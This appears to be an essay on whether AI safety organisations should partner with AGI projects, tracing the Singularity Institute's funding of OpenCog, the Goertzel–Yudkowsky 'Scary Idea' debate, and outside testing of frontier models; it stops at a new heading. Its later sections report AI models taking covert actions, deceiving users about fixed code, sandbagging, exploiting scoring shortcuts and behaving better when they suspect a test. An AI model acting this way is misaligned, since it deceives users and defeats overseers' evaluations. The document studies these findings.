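# Whether AI safety organisations should partner with projects that build AGI

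## The question, and the first case: the Singularity Institute and OpenCog

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. An AGI project is a team, company or community that is trying to build one. A safety organisation is a body whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of advanced AI and which does not itself build leading systems. Safety organisations do research, test other people's models, advise governments and argue in public, and most of them eventually have to decide how to deal with AGI projects.

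A safety organisation has roughly three choices. It can compete with an AGI project, by starting a rival effort or by drawing money and talent away from it. It can stay apart, publishing its research and warnings for the project to use or ignore. Or it can partner with the project, which means agreeing to exchange advice, staff, money or access, or to do research together. Access here means whatever the project lets outsiders see or use, from a public model up to training records and conversations with staff.

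The answer depends a good deal on whether the project is open or closed. An open project publishes its code, designs or model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) for anyone to inspect and reuse. A closed company keeps its most capable models, code and training records private. It can therefore offer a partner access that nobody else can, while an open project has already made much of this material public.

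Any partnership raises two worries. One is speed-up, the time by which the safety organisation's help brings dangerous capability forward. The other is that the organisation might lose its independence, meaning its ability to choose its questions, reach unwelcome findings and publish them without penalty.

The best-documented partnerships date from 2025 and 2026 and involve closed companies, which let outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test their models. People were arguing about whether safety organisations should partner with AGI projects about fifteen years earlier, over OpenCog, an open-source project with a handful of programmers. By then the Singularity Institute, a safety organisation, had already paid some of those programmers' wages.

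### A grant, two programmers and a title

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and main thinker, held that nobody should build AGI before working out a theory of how to make it safe, which he called "Friendly AI". OpenCog is a project to build AGI in which several methods, including probabilistic reasoning and evolutionary program learning, work on one shared store of knowledge. OpenCog's founder, Ben Goertzel, ran an AI software company called Novamente, which supplied the project's first code.

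In 2008 SIAI and Novamente gave OpenCog its seed funding. *The Open Cognition Project*, OpenCog's front page from around the beginning of 2009, lists SIAI as a founding sponsor and "major contributor of funding", and Novamente as the sponsor that mostly supplied people. The money went into programming. From January 2008 SIAI paid for a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Google paid for eleven students that summer through its Summer of Code scheme. In October about thirty people came to a developers' meeting, more than expected because of interest from the Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference. SIAI and OpenCog also shared publicity. In a message on the opencog-dev mailing list, *OpenCog Planet Blog, GSoC post, new lists, daily reports to opencog-dev*, a developer collects material at Goertzel's request for a post on SIAI's blog.

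The front page also gave OpenCog's long-term goal as the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", which included tools and protocols for AGI safety. This was a slightly odd goal for SIAI to fund, given what Yudkowsky believed.

Goertzel became SIAI's Director of Research when the grant was made, and the two sides later gave different accounts of what the title meant. He explained his view in an October 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. He wrote that he took the title while SIAI was helping to fund OpenCog, and that OpenCog was the only research he ever directed there. Other people ran the rest, which he said suited him. By his account, people occasionally talked about working in a more unified way, but nothing came of it. He thought all this was ordinary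 for a small start-up.

SIAI's people remembered a weaker connection. One of them, writing on LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, objected to anyone calling Goertzel a former SIAI researcher. This person wrote that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas, and that SIAI had only funded one of his projects because Tyler Emerson, then its executive director, thought it a good idea. By this account, the grant and the title were responses to outside critics. SIAI funded OpenCog because some critics had said it wrote no code, and gave a professor a title because others had said Yudkowsky had no academic credentials. Neither step made the critics more favourable, and the same person later called the title a mistake on Emerson's part.

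Both accounts agree that the Director of Research did not direct the institute's research, but they disagree about whether that was harmless. The title did mislead people. According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, he was responsible for "overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division". When a reader of the LessWrong post *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program* asked who was doing any actual Friendly AI work, another guessed that this had been Goertzel's job before he left. SIAI helped get some code released and could list a professor on its staff, but neither account mentions a right to review OpenCog's design or ask for a delay, or any safety work that the grant was meant to fund.

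The tie weakened when Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel eventually gave up a title that no longer matched anything he did. There was no open quarrel, and he stayed on as an adviser. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) still listed him as one in June 2011. Pitt, one of the two programmers SIAI had paid, was by then working on OpenCog in Hong Kong under a two-year grant. The engineering therefore continued after SIAI had stepped back, which is a caution for safety organisations that think of a grant as a way to buy influence.

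### Kruel's argument for trying again

The proposal to renew the tie came from outside both organisations. Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member and persistent critic of SIAI, had been asking well-known people what they would do with $100,000 that they had to give to charity. He published Goertzel's answer in *Ben Goertzel on Charity* around the first half of 2011 (November 2009 was about a year and a half earlier, according to a reply in the thread). Goertzel said he would give the money to OpenCog. He added that with $100 million, he would have to look into which other charities deserved some of it.

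Kruel concluded that SIAI was not the only way to work towards a good outcome from AGI, and that it should cooperate more closely with other AGI projects. When commenters pressed him, he said cooperation would let SIAI estimate how far a project had got and influence its developers to be careful. He added that Goertzel's group took an experimental approach to safety, while SIAI had only theory, so SIAI could learn from whatever worked.

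The commenters' main criticism was that neither lesson followed from the quotation, in which a founder recommended his own project. To anyone who took that as objective truth, one commenter replied, "I have a project for you to fund." The criticism is right, because a founder's praise for his own project is weak evidence that it deserves funding. Suppose he would praise it with probability 0.98 if it deserved the money and 0.95 if it did not. Hearing the praise then multiplies the odds that it deserves the money by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which would move a funder from 50% to a bit under 51%.

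Kruel replied that SIAI's opinion of itself deserves the same discount, and elsewhere in the thread he called it essential to listen to people outside that community as well. This seems fair. He also argued that Goertzel differed from an ordinary founder because he had once been inside SIAI and now preferred something else. Kruel suggested that if Vassar left to start a rival project, that would count as evidence against SIAI. It would, but Vassar would be changing his mind. Goertzel had disagreed with the institute all along, so his preference for OpenCog in 2011 was not new evidence.

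One commenter saw a deeper difficulty in that Yudkowsky and Goertzel each thought his own approach was best and the other's was useless or harmless, and an outsider like Kruel could not judge the technical arguments. The commenter argued that people can act well without understanding a matter only when there is an authority they can trust, they can safely learn by trial and error, their instincts serve them well, or someone who did understand has already made their surroundings safe. None of these conditions obviously applied to AGI. Most funders are still in Kruel's position.

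Kruel had combined two separate questions, which the replies mostly missed. The first was whether OpenCog deserved a donation. That depends on how good OpenCog was, and Goertzel's word is almost no evidence of that. The second was whether SIAI should have had some working contact with OpenCog, which depends on other things. If anything, a low opinion of a founder's judgement strengthens the case for watching the project and urging care on it, so long as the project has some chance of succeeding. Kruel's reasons for cooperating have to be judged without the quotation that prompted them.

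OpenCog was open source, so in principle anyone could estimate its progress by reading the code. A commenter named Louie had downloaded it in November 2009, found what seemed to be empty stubs with notes explaining that Novamente had not yet released the missing pieces, and concluded that one had to join the inner circle to contribute anything. OpenCog's developers replied somewhat heatedly that they had ported all the major features during 2008 and 2009 and that the core framework compiled and ran without any proprietary parts. Louie granted that his information was old, and both sides apologised. An interested programmer had been unable to tell from the published code even whether the system ran, but found out from a few messages with its developers. This supports Kruel's case, but only modestly, because the exchange required no partnership.

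OpenCog's plans gave SIAI a chance to urge care. One of the project's developers wrote in the thread that he had put "consultation with SIAI" into the latter part of its roadmap, to improve the odds that the system would stay friendly once it began improving itself. The same roadmap projected full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021.

SIAI could learn from OpenCog's experiments only if they made progress. A sceptic in the thread argued that OpenCog could succeed only if some AGI program was simple enough to write with existing software tools and OpenCog's developers had the right idea of how to write it. He thought it extremely unlikely that both were true. A developer replied that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and, with adequate funding, would probably take no more than about twenty years. If the sceptic was right, SIAI had little to learn or fear from OpenCog. Each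 of Kruel's reasons likewise gets stronger as the project's prospects improve.

The best case for staying apart came from a commenter who saw nothing wrong with the existing arrangement. People who believed in Yudkowsky's strategy worked at SIAI, the commenter argued, and people who thought it a poor one worked on something else. If he was wrong, he would fail and a group with a better strategy would succeed. Research usually sorts itself out this way, which works because a failed research programme usually hurts only its funders. In AGI, however, the feared outcome is that a project succeeds at building the system but fails to make it safe. Another commenter pointed out that success at exterminating humanity is also a kind of success, so it is not enough to ask which institute is more likely to succeed.

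### The "Scary Idea"

How much any of this matters depends on how dangerous OpenCog would be if it worked, which was the main disagreement between the two sides. Goertzel called SIAI's view the "Scary Idea" and summarised it as the claim that going ahead towards advanced AGI without a design for provably safe AGI is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He wrote his essay about it after commenters on his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. He agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he rejected the claim that this was "highly likely", and he thought that nasty people misusing early systems was the more pressing danger.

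He also complained that nobody had ever written the argument down, so he assembled one himself from four premises and responded to them in the 2010 essay. Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's new executive director, debated him in writing in early 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) covers many of the same points.

The argument begins from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this fairly plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might tend to bring some sense of connection to other beings. His stronger reply in the dialogue was that the claim was beside the point, because nobody proposes to build a random mind. He planned to give a system a friendly-looking set of goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society.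 He recalled making this argument in 2010 to Anna Salamon of SIAI, a guest lecturer in a class he co-taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she fell back on saying that the risk was at least not zero, and that with such stakes it was better to be safe than sorry.

Muehlhauser replied that goals and intelligence are independent. An extremely capable machine could have the sole goal of reshaping every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, and it would have no reason to change that goal, since doing so would be a poor way to achieve it. Goertzel thought such a system was probably impossible. He said real minds run partly on processes that no explicit goal governs, so they would drift away from stupid goals. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, but said SIAI had none for the opposite. Neither fully answered the other. Even if a Mickey Mouse machine is possible, OpenCog may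 be unlikely to become one, and a human-like design would not show that OpenCog had human-like values. As a reader of the dialogue pointed out, humans are only one possible kind of person, so a person-like machine need not have human values.

The next claim is that human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would soon drift into something with little respect for ours. Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile. He said they have changed a great deal over time, already take many forms, and have held up fairly well. His reply addresses a slightly different worry from SIAI's. Those changes happened in humans, at a human pace, with other humans around to push back. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if something much more powerful than us held a flawed copy of our values.

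The remaining two premises concern a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes vastly more intelligent in a short time. SIAI's supporters thought this was fairly likely once AGI reached a certain level, and that humans would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought it possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. The last premise is that a hard takeoff from anything but a provably friendly design would probably produce an AGI with no regard for people's right to exist. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of the odds of this, because they would depend on features of the system that researchers would discover over years and decades by experimenting with early systems.

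Let *p* be the chance that an AGI built without a safety proof goes through a hard takeoff, and *q* the chance that such a takeoff ends humanity. The argument then puts the chance of disaster by this route at *p* × *q*. Both must be close to one for disaster to be "almost sure"; 0.95 for each gives about 0.90. Goertzel gave no numbers, but somebody about as unsure as he sounded might say 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.15. That is far from "almost sure", but a 15% chance that a software project ends humanity is still alarming. Goertzel could therefore be right to reject the Scary Idea and still have most of the same reasons for care. He was annoyed when Salamon fell back on "better safe than sorry", which he saw as a retreat, but that position was strong enough for most practical purposes.

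He also objected to the proposed remedy, a proof of safety. He argued that such a proof would rest on assumptions about physics, which physicists revise, that "Friendliness" is too vague to turn into a mathematical goal, and that any intelligent system running on realistic hardware will probably be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow such a proof, but it needed far more computing power than anyone would have. He wanted researchers instead to build early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and video-game characters, study how they think and how ethically they behave, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then choose what to do next, and he listed pausing AGI development among the options. Someone who accepts the Scary Idea would object to the first step of this plan, because one of the early systems might rapidly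 become far more intelligent.

The dialogue did produce one clear result. Goertzel asked SIAI to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition without one. In March 2012 Muehlhauser more or less took the last option. He wrote that the view was common at SIAI but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction, and that he shared Goertzel's frustration. He planned to write up the arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. One LessWrong reader found this strange and summarised the case: takeoff makes the AI immensely powerful, its goals then become permanently fixed, anything short of exactly the right goals is horrible at that level of power, and no AI will arrive at human values by itself. The summary is clear, but Goertzel disputed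 each of these claims and it gives no support for them.

### Whether the dispute rules partnership out

The plainest evidence that it does not is the partnership itself. Goertzel recalled having the same argument with Yudkowsky and Vassar years before, and with Emerson even earlier. Emerson funded OpenCog anyway. The two sides also agreed on much. Muehlhauser opened the dialogue with a list of shared beliefs, including that AGI was likely within the century, that it could be an existential risk, and that a good result would take careful effort. Goertzel did not contest the list.

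The dispute does determine what kind of help makes sense, though. Goertzel himself concluded that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theory on how to build AGI. That is hard to reconcile with paying for two of a project's programmers. By its own beliefs, SIAI chose about the worst form of partnership available in 2008, because it added to the project's abilities and gave SIAI no say over its safety. (Two programmers on OpenCog may well have hardly brought AGI forward at all, but that is a separate matter.) Reviewing designs, monitoring progress and studying early systems together are much easier to defend, even for someone who thinks the project would end in catastrophe if it succeeded.

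Timing is harder to agree on. OpenCog's roadmap put the consultation with SIAI near the end, which is reasonable on Goertzel's view that danger will arrive gradually and visibly. Yudkowsky thought that would be far too late. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript published by Open Philanthropy in 2014, he said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The project would have to have worked with that level of concern from the start. He could imagine taking individual components from a finished system and using them in a safe one, but not adding a safe architecture on top of the whole system.

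Two of the others in the conversation doubted this. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was not convinced that a system was dangerous just because it contained parts that nobody fully understood. Jacob Steinhardt proposed a sliding scale, in which the more technical safety work has been done beforehand, the later in a project's life someone can add safety. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, since someone has to persuade the builders early. This is probably the most useful thing anyone said about the question in those years, because it turns a yes-or-no question into a trade-off. A safety organisation with few finished results has to join a project early and depend on persuasion. SIAI had few results in 2008 and did join early, but it didn't use its position to persuade anybody of anything.

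Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work and do something else if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably harm humanity. He also said that he was stubborn and would follow his own intuition over another person's. So a partner's appeals to caution would have failed, but a written argument that he could check might have persuaded him. SIAI's own director conceded that it had no such argument that he himself found satisfactory. Goertzel listed a pause among humanity's options, but in the same IEET essay he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. A partner who was counting on a pause would therefore have been wise to agree on it with him beforehand, including what would trigger it.

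Because of this disagreement, anyone who holds SIAI's view and thinks the project has a real chance of succeeding should not give it money or engineers. They could still offer advice and take part in joint study, but starting early and agreeing on stopping points would matter more than if both partners saw the risk the same way.

### What became of them

For some years the institute kept open the possibility of building a safe AGI itself. Notes from Open Philanthropy (2011) describe Yudkowsky going to that year's AGI conference, held at Google, hoping to make connections for a future Friendly AI team. In the 2014 transcript he described the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, though he accepted that the work did not have to happen at MIRI itself.

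MIRI has since come to oppose anyone building AGI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that superhuman AI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development. The title fits Goertzel's 2010 label almost exactly, and the book provides the written case he kept asking for, at least in popular form. An organisation with this position could still inspect an AGI project or warn its developers, but it could hardly help them build AGI.

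OpenCog continued, but it did not produce human-level AGI in 2019 to 2021, as its roadmap had projected, and the systems that have since come closest are large neural networks from well-funded companies. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025), presented at that year's AGI conference, describes the project's current version, Hyperon, as "a practical path" to beneficial AGI and to superintelligence beyond it. The ASI Alliance released the first public alpha, the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1, at the Web Summit in Lisbon, according to Robotics and Automation News. The Alliance is a group of organisations, led by Goertzel, that wants AGI to be decentralised, with no single company in control. Goertzel said developers could use the framework to experiment with neural networks, logic systems and evolutionary learning side by side, and that there was still work to be done. The community around OpenCog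 is also still active. Goertzel chairs the AGI Society, whose page for *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, the 2026 meeting, lists a $250 OpenCog Foundation prize for the best student paper among the previous year's awards.

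## What each side can contribute

A contribution is a reason to partner only if the other side could not easily get it alone. SIAI, for example, mainly gave OpenCog money for programmers, which OpenCog could have looked for elsewhere. The table lists the main things each side can offer and how well the other could manage without an agreement.

| What the partner offers | If the project is a closed company | If the project is open |
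|---|---|---|
| *From the safety organisation* | | |
| Tests for dangerous behaviour | It can write its own, but outsiders have to take the results on trust | Anyone can test the published system without asking |
| Threat analysis | It can hire the experts | It can read what others publish, but can seldom pay for more |
| Outside review | It has to invite reviewers, because its methods are private | Anyone may review the code, though few people do |
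| Credibility | It cannot vouch for itself | It needs less, because people can check the code |
| Trained people | It can usually outbid a nonprofit | It depends on volunteers and grants |
| *From the project* | | |
| Systems to study | Outsiders get the public versions | Outsiders can download everything |
| Training records | Outsiders get none | Outsiders get whatever the project publishes |
| Engineers' time | Outsiders get hardly any | Outsiders get a little, through mailing lists |
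| Computing power | Outsiders have to rent their own | The project rarely has any to spare |
| A route from finding to changed design | Outsiders can only apply public pressure | Anyone can change a copy, but the developers control the main version |

### What a safety organisation brings

Safety organisations that work with companies now mostly offer testing, and they specialise in different risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists, among others, SecureBio for biological risks, METR for models that might automate AI research, copy themselves or sabotage work, and Apollo Research for covert and deceptive actions.

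A large company could write most of these tests itself, and its own teams know its systems better than outsiders do. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, sees a role for outsiders in confirming a company's results, testing the same claims by other methods, and adding expertise or extra hands (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025). A company can buy expertise and extra hands from any contractor, but a confirmation is worth something only if it comes from somebody with no stake in the answer. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models. The outsider could also be a government body. Britain's government has had a team testing leading models since November 2023, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

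METR's work on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, illustrates what a careful tester adds. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's own staff could have done the same review, but readers have reason to prefer an outside estimate because OpenAI can benefit from either a high figure, which impresses customers, or a low one, which reassures regulators.

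Threat analysis means working out which abilities would let somebody cause a disaster, so that tests measure those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of checking whether questions about laboratory protocols cover the step that holds back a would-be maker of biological weapons. Another example is checking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. Companies can largely buy this kind of help. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and scored how useful its guidance was. A project like OpenCog could not have paid for such a panel, but it could read published threat analysis for free.

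Outside review matters most when a project is about to do something it cannot undo. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, but in 2025 it released the weights of one family, gpt-oss, which anyone could then retrain. To estimate the danger beforehand, it retrained the model as a malicious user might and tested how capable it could become in biology or hacking. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results and recommending improvements. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response, listed the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the rest. This is a good example of advice having an effect, though the account is OpenAI's own, and the advice changed how the company measured the danger rather than the model itself. A project that publishes its code every day has no comparable launch, so its partner would have to review designs earlier, while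 the developers are still choosing between them.

In 2008 the partnership gave SIAI credibility by adding a professor to its staff list. Today companies have more to gain from a safety organisation's good name, since the public cannot inspect their systems. Trained people help a small open project most. Goertzel and Joel Pitt, one of the two programmers SIAI had paid, complained in 2012 that neither funders nor individual researchers gave much attention to the ethics of AGI. One full-time safety researcher would have made a visible difference on a team of a handful of programmers.

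### What a project brings

A safety organisation can pay to use a closed company's public models like any other customer, but partners get much more. OpenAI has given testers early versions of models before release, versions with fewer safeguards, and some of its own test results. It offers to pay all its assessors, whatever they find, though some decline. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have also had access since GPT-5 to reasoning traces, which record the intermediate reasoning a model produces while it works. Traces matter because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which testers call sandbagging, and the trace may be the only place where this shows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for a single report that year.

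When a project publishes its model's weights, outside testers can usually evaluate the model without asking permission. METR labels most of its evaluations "Partnership" in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but its June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of models with public weights, had no company involvement. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch, though the companies may have tested others privately. Outside testers can test the rest and publish the results wherever the weights are public.

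Public weights or code do not show what data the developers trained on, or what they tried and abandoned. As the LessWrong commenter Louie discovered with OpenCog, a competent programmer can read published code and still need the developers to explain whether it runs. Developers' time and computing power are both scarce in an open project, so the safety organisation is more likely to supply computing power than to receive it. In a partnership with a large company, the safety organisation is more likely to be the one receiving it. OpenAI asked its gpt-oss assessors to review its experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies could have run experiments of that size.

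A safety organisation presumably wants, above all, its findings to change what the project builds. Anyone can copy OpenCog's code and add a safeguard to the copy, but this does little good unless the developers accept the safeguard into the version that people use. Partnering with an open project therefore mainly gives the organisation influence over the developers and some of their working time. With a closed company, the organisation needs access before it can have any influence, and the company may grant access without giving it influence.

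### What OpenCog's developers said they could do

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out what an open project might contribute to safety. They thought nobody could guarantee that an AGI would be friendly, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. In brief, they proposed to:

1. Build the system so that it can hold ethical knowledge in every kind of memory it has, including remembered episodes, habits and explicit rules.
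2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction with people, in lessons suited to its stage of development.
3. Give it a few stable top-level goals, from which it derives the rest.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect it to the "Global Brain", their term for people, computers and the internet taken together, so that many people can train it and inform its goals.
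6. Help people with opposed views to reach real agreement about values, so that there is something coherent to put into those goals.
7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct a member who goes wrong.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Much of this was still a plan. At the time, the top-level goals of OpenCog's virtual characters included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and the developers had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness. The community of AGIs would also have needed Psynese, a mechanism meant to let one OpenCog system understand another's thoughts, but the developers had not yet implemented it.

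Goertzel and Pitt also wrote that research on all nine could go ahead largely independently of any particular AGI design. If so, a safety organisation could do most of it alone and publish the results, and would need OpenCog only to put them into a working system. By 2012 SIAI had some results to offer, and Goertzel and Pitt were polite about its research but did not find it very useful to their project. SIAI was working on provably friendly designs and on how to define humanity's shared wishes, which Goertzel and Pitt thought covered a small part of what an AGI project needed. They added that SIAI had come to prefer closed development.

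They favoured openness, arguing that many readers find more bugs and that outside theorists can point to specific flaws only in a design they can see. They also distrusted small elites, whose members can defect or fall under somebody else's control. They admitted that a malicious group might copy the code and build something terrible with it, and said nobody could weigh these considerations rigorously. The argument about scrutiny matters most for a partnership. Louie's experience suggests that publishing code does not by itself attract useful scrutiny, so an organisation that supplied competent readers would give OpenCog the scrutiny it had expected from openness but not received.

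The ninth proposal is to develop AGI sooner, which looks odd in a list of safety measures. The reasoning is that hardware and programming tools keep improving, so turning the same ideas into AGI would take longer if work began now than if it began in ten years. This slower development would leave more time for ethical theory to keep up.

Waiting for better tools can shorten an AGI project but delay its completion. Suppose AGI needs *W* years of work at today's pace, better tools raise the pace at a continuous rate *g*, and the pace has already grown by a factor *m* when the project begins. The project then takes ln(1 + *gW*/*m*)/*g* years. With 30 years of work and a pace that doubles every five years, a project that starts today takes about 11.8 years. A project that starts in ten years takes about 5.1 years, so it finishes about 15.1 years from now.

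Goertzel and Pitt were right, then, that an early start means slower development. But it also brings AGI more than three years sooner, so the theorists get over six extra years to study a partly built system but over three fewer years in total. This helps them if they learn mainly by experimenting on working systems, as Goertzel believed, but hurts them if they learn mainly by thinking, as Yudkowsky believed. The proposal works only for someone who already agrees with Goertzel, so it can't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky.

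It also assumes that whoever starts early will build AGI first. OpenCog started early, but companies with far more computing power overtook it. Its years of slow development help with safety only if those companies use what its developers learned.

### Teaching a model not to scheme

The proposal to teach an AGI ethics is easier to test. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach an OpenCog character in a shared game world by rewarding or reproaching it for its choices and explaining why. The character would learn about sharing before it learned about justice in the abstract. The teachers would have to keep to their own principles, since the character would be watching them. OpenCog would also start with goals that inclined it to seek the teacher's approval.

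An OpenCog character that seeks its teacher's approval has a reason to behave well in front of the teacher, but it may not behave well elsewhere. The most relevant evidence comes from language models, which learn quite differently but raise the same problem. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to follow written principles, then tested them in situations the training had not covered.

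The researchers studied scheming, which means pretending to share one's developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Since nobody can observe a secret aim directly, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found covert actions in leading models from three companies, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

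They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about it before acting. The principles forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report any breach, treat doubtful cases as breaches, and refuse openly if it could not comply. A model that is only penalised for cheating might learn to cheat more carefully. They hoped that a model that reasons from principles would instead apply them in unfamiliar situations. To check this, other researchers independently built 26 evaluations containing more than 180 situations unlike those in the training.

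Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about thirtyfold in each, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). A few serious failures remained. OpenAI also used its own set of conversations that resemble real use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, which still leaves about one conversation in seven. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two falls are only loosely comparable.

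The researchers could not fully explain the smaller fall, but they suspected that the models recognised tests. They edited the reasoning traces to find out whether this mattered. A model schemed more when they removed its thoughts about being tested, and less when they inserted such thoughts. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary training to make the models more capable had also made them more likely to recognise a test.

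Some of the thirtyfold fall may therefore have happened because o3 recognised more of the tests and behaved well in them, but probably not all of it. Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and the training changed only how often it recognises one. If it recognised 10% of the tests before training, it would have to recognise about 97% afterwards for covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%. A rise that large seems unlikely, though a model might recognise a test without writing this down, and nobody could count those cases.

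The difficulty remains with newer models. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores on a test might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it showed little sign of deliberately underperforming. But OpenAI reported in May 2026 that in 52% of these samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison samples.

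The evidence partly supports Goertzel and Pitt's proposal. Teaching a system principles, along with the reasons for them, does seem to change how it behaves in situations it has not met. But its teachers would still need a way to watch it when it did not know they were there, and the proposal doesn't include one. OpenCog might have an advantage here, because it stores part of its knowledge as explicit logical statements, which may be easier to inspect than a neural network's activity. This would be a natural subject for a safety organisation and an open project to study together.

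The study also shows how two partners can divide the work. OpenAI led most of the training and supplied the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, built training situations, and could read a limited amount of the models' hidden reasoning during the project. OpenAI could perhaps have done everything itself, but the results would have been less credible. Apollo needed OpenAI's consent to retrain o3 or read its private reasoning. If the models had been open and Apollo could pay for the computing, it could have run a similar study alone, but it would still have needed the developers to get the training into the next version.

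### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A partner with access may still see nothing change. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler studied how often companies respond to outside findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety policies.

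Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers did little better. The researchers could trace some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

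These figures are discouraging, but they probably overstate how often companies ignore outsiders. A company that quietly fixes a fault, or announces a fix without saying who found the fault, counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true rate of response would be 57% rather than 14%. Outsiders can't tell how many were fixed, which is a problem for a safety organisation that wants to know whether its work is worth doing. The sample also covers outside evaluation in general, so it doesn't show whether companies respond more often to testers they have invited, which a funder considering a partnership would want to know.

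Some critics think evaluations do harm. A writer from the campaign group ControlAI argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that the theory of how evaluations lead to safety is broken, that they shift the burden of proof away from AI companies, and that the evaluators are not really independent. The writer finds public warnings from leading experts more useful in campaigning than technical results out of context. The Belfer Center figures give the first charge some support, since a finding that changes neither a model nor a law has not made anybody safer. But Casper and his co-authors favour giving evaluation more force. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes.

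An open project could adopt much of this with little effort. OpenCog's developers could log each safety finding in public and link it to the code change that addressed it, so anyone could count how many findings they had acted on. A handful of programmers would have more trouble finding time to make the changes, so a partner who sends an engineer along with the findings probably has a better chance of seeing them used.

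## Competing with the project instead of helping it

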